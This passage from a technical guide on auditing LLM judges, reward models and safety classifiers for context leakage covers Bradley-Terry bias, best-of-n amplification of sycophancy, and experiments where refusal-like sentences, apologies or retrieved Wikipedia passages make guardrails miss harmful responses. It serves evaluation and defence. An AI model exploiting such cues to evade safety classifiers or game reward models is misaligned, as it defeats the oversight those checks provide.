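A general claim about leakage should still hold with new items, new wordings, another model family and another team. Testers should make these changes one at a time, because if they change everything at once and the effect disappears, they won't know which change was responsible.

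Testing on new items deserves more attention than it usually gets. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed models and LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts (correlation 0.95). When the cue was emotional tone, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether an LLM judge changed its verdict. Results from ten more models on the same items can therefore agree because the items are peculiar. The contrast between HarmBench and WildGuard is a similar warning.

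New wordings should vary the strength of the cue as well as its phrasing, because an effect that grows with the strength of the cue is harder to dismiss as a reaction to added text. All eight typed models reacted more to a claim that 90% of people preferred an answer than to a claim that 60% did.

Testing a result on a new model family should involve a model unrelated to those already tested. Gupta and colleagues describe their judges as spanning several families, but their version of R1 is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so it is related to both of the other judges.

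Another team can find mistakes that the first team's checks missed. Lukassen and colleagues took their items from CALM, an existing benchmark of judge biases, and found that most of the invented citations in its released file were attached to the wrong answers. The better answer also always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations, shuffled the answers and found that typed models distrust citations, whereas CALM had described judges as trusting them.

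A good replication of the consequence-notice result would also need to be larger. If a grader's verdicts under the notice and under a placebo notice differed on 10% of responses, detecting the HarmBench average of −2.7 points would take about 1,070 responses. First estimates are often too large, so planning for half that effect would be safer, and that would take about 4,300. Gupta and colleagues had 150 in each group of safety responses, enough to reliably detect a shift of about 7 points.

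```
RESPONSES     4,300 new, subtly harmful responses from at
              least two sources

NOTICES       Low scores lead to retraining (4 wordings)
PLACEBO TEXT  Same heading, length and style, but about
              how the results will be filed

RUNS          Each response twice with a notice and twice
              with the placebo text, in shuffled order

JUDGES        At least three unrelated families, including
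              models released in late 2026, plus one of the
              original judges
```

That is 17,200 judgments per judge. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for judges from 2026. At those prices, this would cost roughly $5 to $125 per judge.

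## Testing reward models

A reward model needs a slightly different leakage test from an LLM judge because its training usually determines how it ranks answers to the same prompt, but not the overall level of its scores. Irrelevant context can change the ranking, the level or both, and the two kinds of change cause different problems.

### How training on pairs creates a bias

Developers train most reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

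```
P(A preferred to B)  =  1 / ( 1 + e^−gap )
gap                  =  r(x, A) − r(x, B)
loss for one pair    =  −log P(the preferred answer wins)

x = the prompt, including any context     r = the score
```

When two responses have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. When one scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

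Any feature that helps to predict those choices earns weight, whether or not it makes an answer better. Suppose people pick the longer answer in 65% of pairs that are otherwise equal:

```
weight of being longer  =  ln( 0.65 / 0.35 )  =  0.62
```

Suppose an answer is good enough to win 60% of the time against a rival of the same length, which is a lead of 0.41. It loses when it is shorter than its rival, because the rival's 0.62 advantage from length is larger than that lead.

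The model's fit to the data will not reveal this, because Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same kind doesn't help either, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.62. In real data, some of the weight on length may be justified, because longer answers sometimes score higher for containing more information (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

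### Which shifts cancel

Context in the prompt accompanies both answers in a pair. If a line of metadata raises both scores by the same amount c, the gap doesn't change:

```
[ r(x, A) + c ]  −  [ r(x, B) + c ]   =   r(x, A) − r(x, B)
```

The loss doesn't change either, so training doesn't correct c, which can be different for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove this in *Poolwise*. They also show that training on numerical ratings doesn't leave c free in the same way, because that loss compares each score with a rating instead of with another score.

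If the irrelevant line raises response A's score by 0.5 and response B's by only 0.1, the gap between them changes by 0.4 and the ranking may reverse. Training can correct this only if similar lines appear in the training pairs.

| Use of the score | Equal shift for all answers | Shift that differs between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | No effect | Can change the pick |
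| Reinforcement learning that compares answers to one prompt | No effect | Changes what the model learns |
| Passing answers above a fixed score | Changes the pass rate | Can change which answers pass |
| Keeping the best answers from many prompts | Changes which prompts they come from | Can change the selection |

Fixed thresholds transfer badly in practice. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, a related dataset. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain part of that increase.

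Standard benchmarks can't detect such problems because they only compare answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small model, one with each prompt's average human rating in the loss and one without. The version without the average ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version selected the 30% of answers it scored highest from 1,123 new prompts, people had rated the answers selected by the version without the average 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

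Subtracting each prompt's average score to correct for leakage made the selected answers worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because some prompts do attract better answers. A difference in average score between two prompts therefore counts as leakage by itself only if the prompts differ only in the cue.

### Measuring both shifts

The tester takes several answers to one query, including some of similar quality, and scores each of them with the cue and with placebo text. In this invented example, the cue is a line of metadata that applies to all four answers:

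| Answer | Placebo text | Cue | Shift | Shift minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.4 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The common shift is the average, +0.5, which is enough to lift C over a pass mark of 1.0. The last column shows what remains of each answer's shift after subtracting that average. B gained more than A and overtook it, so one of the six pairs reversed and the top answer changed. A test with only A and D would have found no change in ranking, and a test with only one answer could not have separated the common shift from the remainder.

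The report should give the average common shift for the whole test, its spread across prompts, the share of pairs that reversed and the share of prompts with a new top answer. The spread matters because opposite shifts cancel in the average but can still change which answers pass a fixed threshold. As with other grouped items, each prompt counts as one observation.

Scores from different reward models have different scales. With Bradley-Terry training, the gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, as shown above. For other models, the tester can divide each shift by the typical spread of scores among answers to the same prompt.

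Reruns matter less for reward models that output a number directly than for LLM judges, because these models don't sample words at random. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers with three models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.9996 or more. Reward models that write text before scoring still need reruns, and both kinds need the placebo.

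### Identical answers under different prompts

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender, for requests where this should not matter, such as cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B then scored every answer under both versions of the prompt. They analyzed only answers with no demographic words that would need swapping, so the text of each answer was identical under both versions.

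| | Race: white minus Black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Answers that scored higher under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average shift, answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| Average shift, answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The common shift of about 0.24 cancels when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt, but the difference between the last two rows (0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender) remains. The reward model scored answers higher when they had been written for the version of the prompt it was given, even though their text didn't identify a group. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a change of 0.29 raises the probability that the model prefers one of two evenly matched answers from 50% to 57%.

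These figures are averages over two groups of answers, so they don't show how many rankings reversed. They also come from one reward model, and the test had no placebo, such as swapping "left-handed" for "right-handed". But a neutral rewording is unlikely to push about 70% of scores in the same direction.

Wording around the answers can also change rankings for good reasons. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) had five reward models choose between statements from an ethics dataset. When it presented the statements as replies to the same yes/no question every time, the models were right 41.7% to 58.5% of the time. With an instruction that suited the task, they were right 69.3% to 78.7% of the time. This is proper use of context, and a reward model that ignored its prompt would not have improved.

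### Rewritten answers

Most robustness research on reward models changes the answers rather than the prompts. For example, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found that putting a statement such as "I am a woman" before otherwise identical answers changed reward models' preferences.

The broadest of these tests is *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025). They took pairs with a known better answer from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and changed them in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as by paraphrasing or adding typos or punctuation. They then tested ten leading reward models.

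Every type of model lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading, so relying on the format could inflate a model's score. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Other changes mostly preserved the ranking of the responses in each pair but altered their scores drastically, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

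Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on answers and their paraphrases, with a penalty for scoring the two differently:

```
loss  =  ( score − human rating )²  +  α × ( score − paraphrase's score )²
```

| RewardBench category | Standard training: original → changed | With the penalty: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
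| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the fall in both chat categories, although the model was trained on only one of the changes, paraphrasing. However, the fall was smaller partly because the new model started from a lower score. On safety, the new model was worse both before and after the changes.

There is little evidence about context outside the answer. A few changes affect only the prompt, including one that puts a copy of the better answer before the question and tells the model to ignore it. That is much more intrusive than an author label or an earlier score, so the result may not apply to ordinary metadata. The training used only paraphrased answers because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials.

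### Training on causal and neutral variations

A penalty for inconsistency teaches a reward model what to ignore, but a useful grader also has to react to real changes. CROME, a training method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, addresses both. It adds two kinds of artificial pair to the training data:

- **Causal pairs.** A language model identifies what makes an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites the answer to be better or worse in that one respect. The label says which version should win.
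- **Neutral pairs.** A program attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If two answers about tides both appear under a question about baking bread, neither deserves credit for being longer or clearer.

The loss for a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal:

```
tie loss  =  −½ × [ log P(A beats B) + log P(B beats A) ]
```

CROME's main attraction is that nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. On RewardBench, a Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM (an earlier method of adding artificial pairs) and 85.5% with CROME. A related model that compared the two answers directly did better with CROME on 21 of 23 kinds of change in a reconstruction of Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

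CROME's accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to the unchanged pairs, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of CROME's advantage over RRM on changed answers therefore came from its higher accuracy on the unchanged pairs.

The neutral pairs replace the whole question, which makes both answers irrelevant. A leakage test instead keeps a question that the answers address and adds an irrelevant line to the prompt. Srivastava and colleagues report no such test. A tie label also can't correct a shift that moves both answers' scores equally, because the tie loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

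### Separating features inside the model

Other methods aim to meet the invariance condition described earlier by working on the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the prompt and answer before producing a score. Wang and colleagues group answers by a suspect feature, such as length, and penalise the model if the distribution of scores differs between groups. This requires choosing the feature in advance. If longer answers in the data are better on average, the penalty may also remove some of the credit they deserve.

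*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes CausalRM, which is designed to avoid naming features. It splits the representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part can affect the score. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Another component must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that neither ends up empty.

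On ordinary dialogue data, CausalRM ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for a standard model. The researchers then planted a bias in the training data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, then among pairs where only one answer had it, that answer was the preferred one in 16 out of 17, which would give the phrase a weight of ln(16), or about 2.8. In the test data, 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones had the phrase.

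| Reward model | Accuracy after the planted bias | Change from clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM, which only compresses the representation | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

If the phrase was added to each answer independently, exactly one answer would have it in 42% of test pairs. A standard model that always preferred the answer with the phrase in those pairs would score about 62%, so the phrase seems to have outweighed nearly everything else when only one answer had it.

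CausalRM's result is impressive, but its design doesn't fully explain it. The second predictor drives anything that predicts preferences out of the non-causal part, and the planted phrase did predict preferences in this training data. On its own, that step would leave the phrase in the causal part, which determines the score. CausalRM also compresses the causal part, as InfoRM does, and this may account for some of the benefit.

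This work examined two features of the answer, its length and the phrase. Two newer repairs also deal with features of the answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five, including exclamation marks and bold text, and *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts for attributes such as length and confidence. A developer can't assume that any of these methods would stop an earlier score in the prompt from affecting the reward. If the cue is metadata, leaving it out of the prompt may be easier than retraining.

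### How optimisation magnifies a bias

A bias that rarely changes a single comparison can have a large effect once a system selects answers by their score. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for how this changes the frequency of any feature:

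```
change in frequency  =  n × covariance( g, U^(n−1) )

g = 1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not
U = share of the model's answers that score no higher
```

When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on how common the feature is among those answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers have an irrelevant feature that adds 0.3 to the score, and the rest of the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The bonus reverses the ranking of only about 4% of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows how often the selected answer has the feature, with the 0.62 from the length example for comparison.

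| Answers to choose from | Feature adds 0.3 | Feature adds 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 58% | 65% |
| 16 | 63% | 75% |
| 64 | 67% | 82% |

Training on the score can have a larger effect. In the standard theory, a bonus of b for a feature multiplies the odds that an answer has it by e^(β × b), where β is the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. With b = 0.3 and β = 10, a feature that appeared in 50% of answers would appear in 95%. A common shift has no such effect in either case, because it gives every answer to the prompt the same bonus.

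Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As n increased, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward has, including the tendency to correct mistakes.

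The user's remark is context outside the answer, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The reward model scored the answers only with the remark present, and it might have given some wrong answers higher scores even without it. Scoring the same 128 answers without the remark would show how much of the gap the remark caused.

Demir and colleagues examined how a prompt cue affects training. They started with a model whose fine-tuning examples contained no references to people, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a method that compares rewards only among answers to the same prompt. The model became more helpful, but its yes/no decisions about people came to depend more on race and gender. LLM judges, which read one answer at a time, also gave it lower marks for keeping its tone and content independent of the person's group. GRPO cancels the shift of 0.24 common to answers to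 the same prompt, so the likely cause is the smaller part that varied between answers. Four modified training methods slowed this effect, but none prevented it.

Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments show that pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to the outcome of training. InfoRM ranked 66.1% of pairs correctly, and the standard reward model ranked 67.9% correctly. The language model answered 66.9% of the problems correctly before reinforcement learning, 67.8% after training with the standard reward model, and 48.0% after training with InfoRM. InfoRM's reward diverged sharply from the true accuracy during training, but the experiments don't identify the flaw that the training exploited.

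Giving reward models more answers to choose from does not always increase the better model's share of wins, excluding ties. GPT-4 compared answers selected by CROME with those selected by a standard reward model. With four answers to choose from, CROME won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Ties were rarer with 32 answers, but in both cases CROME won 67% of the comparisons that were not ties.

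Repairing one bias in a reward model can also lead training to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which a model trained to exploit only a reward model's preference for length, or only its preference for agreement, came to write longer answers and to agree more. After a repair, testers should therefore repeat the tests for other cues, using answers from the newly trained model.

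## Testing safety classifiers

A safety classifier's verdict usually triggers an action directly, such as blocking a message or sending it to a moderator. The flip rate alone doesn't measure whether a cue made those actions better or worse, because a flip can be a newly missed harm, a newly caught one, or a false alarm that appears or disappears.

### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is a verdict that goes from right to wrong, and a positive flip is one that goes from wrong to right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used both terms earlier for model updates, where a negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For a safety classifier, what a flip means depends on the text:

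| | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful text** | Newly missed harm (negative) | Newly caught harm (positive) |
| **Harmless text** | False alarm removed (positive) | New false alarm (negative) |

A cue that pushes every verdict towards "safe" therefore looks damaging on harmful text and helpful on harmless text. Two differences summarise its effect:

```
change in miss rate         =  (negative − positive flips) / harmful items
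change in false alarm rate  =  (negative − positive flips) / harmless items
```

As with the net shift, the grader's randomness doesn't bias these two differences.

### Harmless documents beside harmful requests

Many systems search for documents and add them to the user's request, so a guardrail that checks the request may receive the documents too. She et al. collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and retrieved the five best-matching passages in English Wikipedia for each query, each passage at least 1,000 characters long. Five models classified every query with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this task, and two were general OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers prompted to do the same.

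The test of output guardrails used 54,179 responses that eight language models wrote to the queries with passages. The same five models judged each response twice, once with the passages in the query and once without.

| | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% (150 flips checked by hand) |

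The worst case was Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail, with a flip rate of 24% and about 90% of its flips negative:

```
1,000 harmful queries × 24%     =  240 flips
240 × 90% from right to wrong   =  216 newly missed
240 × 10% from wrong to right   =   24 newly caught

rise in missed harm             =  192 queries, or 19.2 points
```

The miss rate rose by an average of 7.3 points across the five models. Multiplying the average flip rate by the average imbalance (72% minus 28%) gives only 4.8 points. The actual rise is larger because the model that flipped most often also had the largest imbalance, so an audit should do this calculation for each model separately.

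The output results are harder to interpret. She and colleagues checked only 30 flips per model, and the number that were negative ranged from 10 for Llama Guard 3 to 24 for Llama Guard 4. They take the 64% as evidence that guardrails often miss harmful content they had previously flagged. But they also labelled 50 flips on responses to harmless queries. Of all 200 flips, 127 were negative and only 107 went from unsafe to safe, so at least 20 of the negative flips were new false alarms.

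A model's stability on inputs was also a poor guide to its stability on outputs. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on inputs and the highest on outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on inputs and the most stable on outputs.

She and her colleagues don't report a rerun rate, so some of the 10.9% is probably noise. Noise can't explain the rise in missed harm, though, because it would have produced about as many corrections as errors.

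### Why topic association is not enough

An obvious explanation is semantic leakage. A passage about the chemistry or history of a dangerous subject might lead the classifier to treat a request about that subject as educational. If so, adding more such passages should increase the effect, and passages on unrelated topics should have almost no effect.

She and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten. A single passage caused most of the flips, and adding more caused few additional ones. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on outputs rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by no more than 1.5 points. The direction of the flips changed more than their rate. As the number of passages grew from one to ten, the share of Llama Guard 4's input flips that were negative rose from 55% to 95%.

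They then replaced the matching passages with random ones from the same collection. On inputs, the random passages caused fewer flips for three models but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. On outputs, the random passages lowered the flip rate of four models, but only by 1.4 to 2.6 points. The topic of the passage therefore matters somewhat for most of the models, but random passages still have much of the effect.

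The results on 1,569 harmless queries suggest a simpler account, in which the passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query. Input guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts on these queries, and 67% of the changes were towards "safe", close to the 72% on harmful queries. She et al. suggest that guardrails associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when the input gets complicated.

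The flips may also have come from the template around the passages, which gave instructions to answer a question using the documents. The control had no template. This explanation fits the pattern of flips rather well, because the template is added with the first passage and doesn't grow as more passages are added. A control with the template but no passages would have tested it.

### Apologies, citations and other cues in the answer

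*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts. Each judge chose the safer of two answers or called a tie. The five cues tested were an apology at the start, an invented source, a closing offer of further help, a longer rewording with the same meaning, and the order of the two answers.

The researchers tested each cue in two ways. In the first test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that contained the cue, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the cued copy's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of pairs. In the second, the pairs came from two different models. The researchers added the cue to all of one model's answers and recorded the change in that model's win rate. The table gives the median across the 11 judges, with the range in brackets.

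| Cue | Against its own copy | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | +48 (−49 to +97) | +6 (−8 to +15) |
| Invented source | −7 (−48 to +2) | −5 (−8 to 0) |
| Offer of help | 0 (−17 to +10) | 0 (−1 to +2) |
| Longer wording | −5 (−25 to +8) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Being first | 0 (−36 to +64) | −4 (−29 to +18) |

The figure of 97 is for GPT-4 Turbo, which almost always called the apologetic copy safer. When two answers are otherwise identical, the slightest preference decides every comparison, so the first test measures how consistent a preference is but reveals little about how strong it is. In the second test, the apology raised a model's win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. This is still far more than the judges' inconsistency, since rerunning the comparison changed no win rate by more than 0.6 points.

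Answer order had large effects in opposite directions on different judges, which the medians don't show. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer by 29 points, and Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18. Judges also differed in how they scored apologies, which Command R marked down in both tests.

How often a model agreed with human annotators didn't predict how well it resisted the cues. Apologies barely affected Command R Plus, but it agreed with the annotators on only 62% of pairs, tied for the lowest. GPT-4o Mini agreed on 69%, but an apology moved its win rates by 12 points.

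*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on safe/unsafe verdicts, with some newer judges. It placed nine fixed pieces of text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the replies. Most of the eight judges' verdicts barely changed. But one text that resembled a refusal turned 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" (19.9%), compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A different text did the same to 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. No text changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is also a purpose-built guardrail. The paper didn't test any frontier models as judges.

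Their flip rate counts only verdicts that were right to begin with, so it leaves out positive flips. One text has a flip rate of 0.0% for Llama Guard 4, even though it led the guardrail to catch 16 harmful replies it had previously missed.

The rerun rates also need a small correction. Zhou and colleagues count a reply as unstable if any of three runs differs. For a yes/no verdict, this rate is 1.5 times the rate at which two runs disagree. DeepSeek's 4.8% therefore corresponds to a two-run rate of 3.2%, about the same as its highest flip rate of 3.5%, so their conclusion that DeepSeek's flips could all be noise still holds.

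### Why an apology goes with safe answers

Most apologies in a safety dataset come from models that refused a harmful request. Developers often build training data for guardrails by having a safety-trained model write the harmless responses and a model without safety training write the harmful ones. The safety-trained model tends to refuse, so refusals correlate with "harmless" labels.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often refusals are labelled harmful in two training sets. In WildGuardMix, which is widely used, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful". A classifier trained on WildGuardMix gets no examples of harmful responses that contain a refusal, so nothing in the data limits how much weight it gives to refusal wording.

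Feng and colleagues then added refusal sentences to the start of harmful responses. They used three other sentences as placebo text, including "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows the share of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of three sentences turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Guardrail | Training data | Refusals | Placebo text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
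| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining the danger or offering other help. The two guardrails trained on it reacted barely more to refusals than to the placebo. This fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the guardrails also differ in base model and training method.

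Treating an opening apology as a sign of safety probably improves accuracy on ordinary data, since a response that begins with one usually is a refusal. A classifier that does this will also score higher on an accuracy benchmark built like the training data. The error can show up only on harmful responses that begin with an apology.

### The audit procedure

The paired prompts, reruns and placebo text work as they do for other graders. A safety audit adds some requirements about the items and the counting:

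1. Collect harmful and harmless items for each category of harm in the policy.
2. Separate the borderline items from the clear ones.
3. Run every version of the prompt on all of them, in the role (input or output) that the classifier has in practice.
4. Count negative and positive flips separately for each category.
5. Convert the results into expected errors at the real rate of harmful traffic.

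The harmless items should include near misses. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service that a software company paid for, measured ordinary errors, not leakage, but its choice of items is worth copying. It used 1,179 harmful messages and 1,153 harmless ones, covering fraud, bullying and four other categories. Of the harmless messages, 171 were harmful ones with only the harmful element removed, and the service wrongly flagged 10 of them. It also flagged 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the other 358, which were warnings, accounts of past incidents and everyday chat, so a test with only those would have found no false alarms.

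The same audit shows why one overall figure isn't enough. The service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by third parties. Results on synthetic text may also be too optimistic. All the messages were synthetic, and the service caught just 19 of 28 harmful ones from a language model that hadn't helped write the main set.

Some categories of harm are clearer than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether responses were safe. On English prompts about violence and other overt harms, pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.60. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was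 −0.04. Most verdicts there were "safe", so judges would often have agreed by chance.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a classifier is accurate either. GPT-4o Mini gave the same safety verdict on each of those advice responses in all six languages, but so would a classifier that calls everything safe. A classifier can also have a low flip rate because it ignores context that should count, as Alloula and colleagues found, so each category needs a positive control in which the context should change the verdict.

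Borderline items can dominate an overall result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and on 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. A pooled rate would depend mostly on how many questions the tester took from each.

A practical way to find these items is to look for disagreement between labelers. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) had three guard models label each request and response, and separated the unanimous cases from the disputed ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) ranks items by how evenly annotators split between "safe" and "unsafe". Experts disagree too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If reviewers can't agree on a label, the tester can't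 call a flip negative or positive, and should report only whether it went towards "safe" or "unsafe".

### From test results to real traffic

Harmful items make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful items and 600 harmless ones. The classifier flagged 4,241 of the harmful items, missed 1,520 and wrongly flagged 29 harmless ones, so 99.3% of its flags were correct. The next table applies the same error rates to 100,000 messages.

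| Harmful share | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% (the test set) | 66,672 | 23,896 | 456 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 7,362 | 2,638 | 4,350 | 62.9% |
| 1% | 736 | 264 | 4,785 | 13.3% |
| 0.05% | 37 | 13 | 4,831 | 0.8% |

The rate in the last row is realistic for some harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that error rates from its deliberately difficult tests don't represent average traffic.

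Leakage needs the same conversion. Suppose an audit finds these flip rates for a cue, after subtracting the flips that reruns would cause (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Effect per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.1% | 4% | 1% | 40 newly missed, 10 newly caught |
| Harmless, borderline | 2% | 3% | 2% | 600 new false alarms, 400 removed |
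| Harmless, clear | 97.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,958 new false alarms, 979 removed |

The flip rate would be 3.4% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of message, but 0.4% in real traffic. The cue adds 30 missed harms and 1,179 false alarms per million messages. Most of those false alarms come from clear messages, where a small test would show almost no effect from the cue. The report should give the two numbers separately, because how to weigh missed harms against extra work for moderators depends on the harm.

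The conversion also depends on the harmless items being typical, but She and colleagues took theirs from two benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms. On those queries, the Wikipedia passages removed more false alarms than they added. Ordinary messages trigger few false alarms, so the benefit in real use would be much smaller.

Small samples are a particular problem for clearly harmless messages, because these make up nearly all the traffic and even a tiny error rate can cause many false alarms. If none of n messages produces a new false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper limit). Tuzhykov handles the same uncertainty well when estimating ordinary false alarms. The audited service raised none on about 115 harmless English messages in the payment fraud category, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.2%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, as few as 20%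 of its flags might then be correct. The audit reports this cautious figure instead of the 100% calculated from the raw counts.

Ruling out a rate of new false alarms above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages, none of which triggers one. This is less work than it sounds, because a random sample of real traffic is nearly all harmless, and people need to label only the messages whose verdicts change.

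## Whether explanations or internal activity reveal leakage

A paired test needs at least two runs per item, and it detects only the cues that somebody thought to vary. Most LLM judges already write a reason for each verdict, so an auditor could look for leakage in those reasons. If the judge is an open model, the auditor can also inspect the numbers it computes while reaching a verdict. Either method would need only one ordinary run per item if it were reliable.

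### Labels that the reasons don't mention

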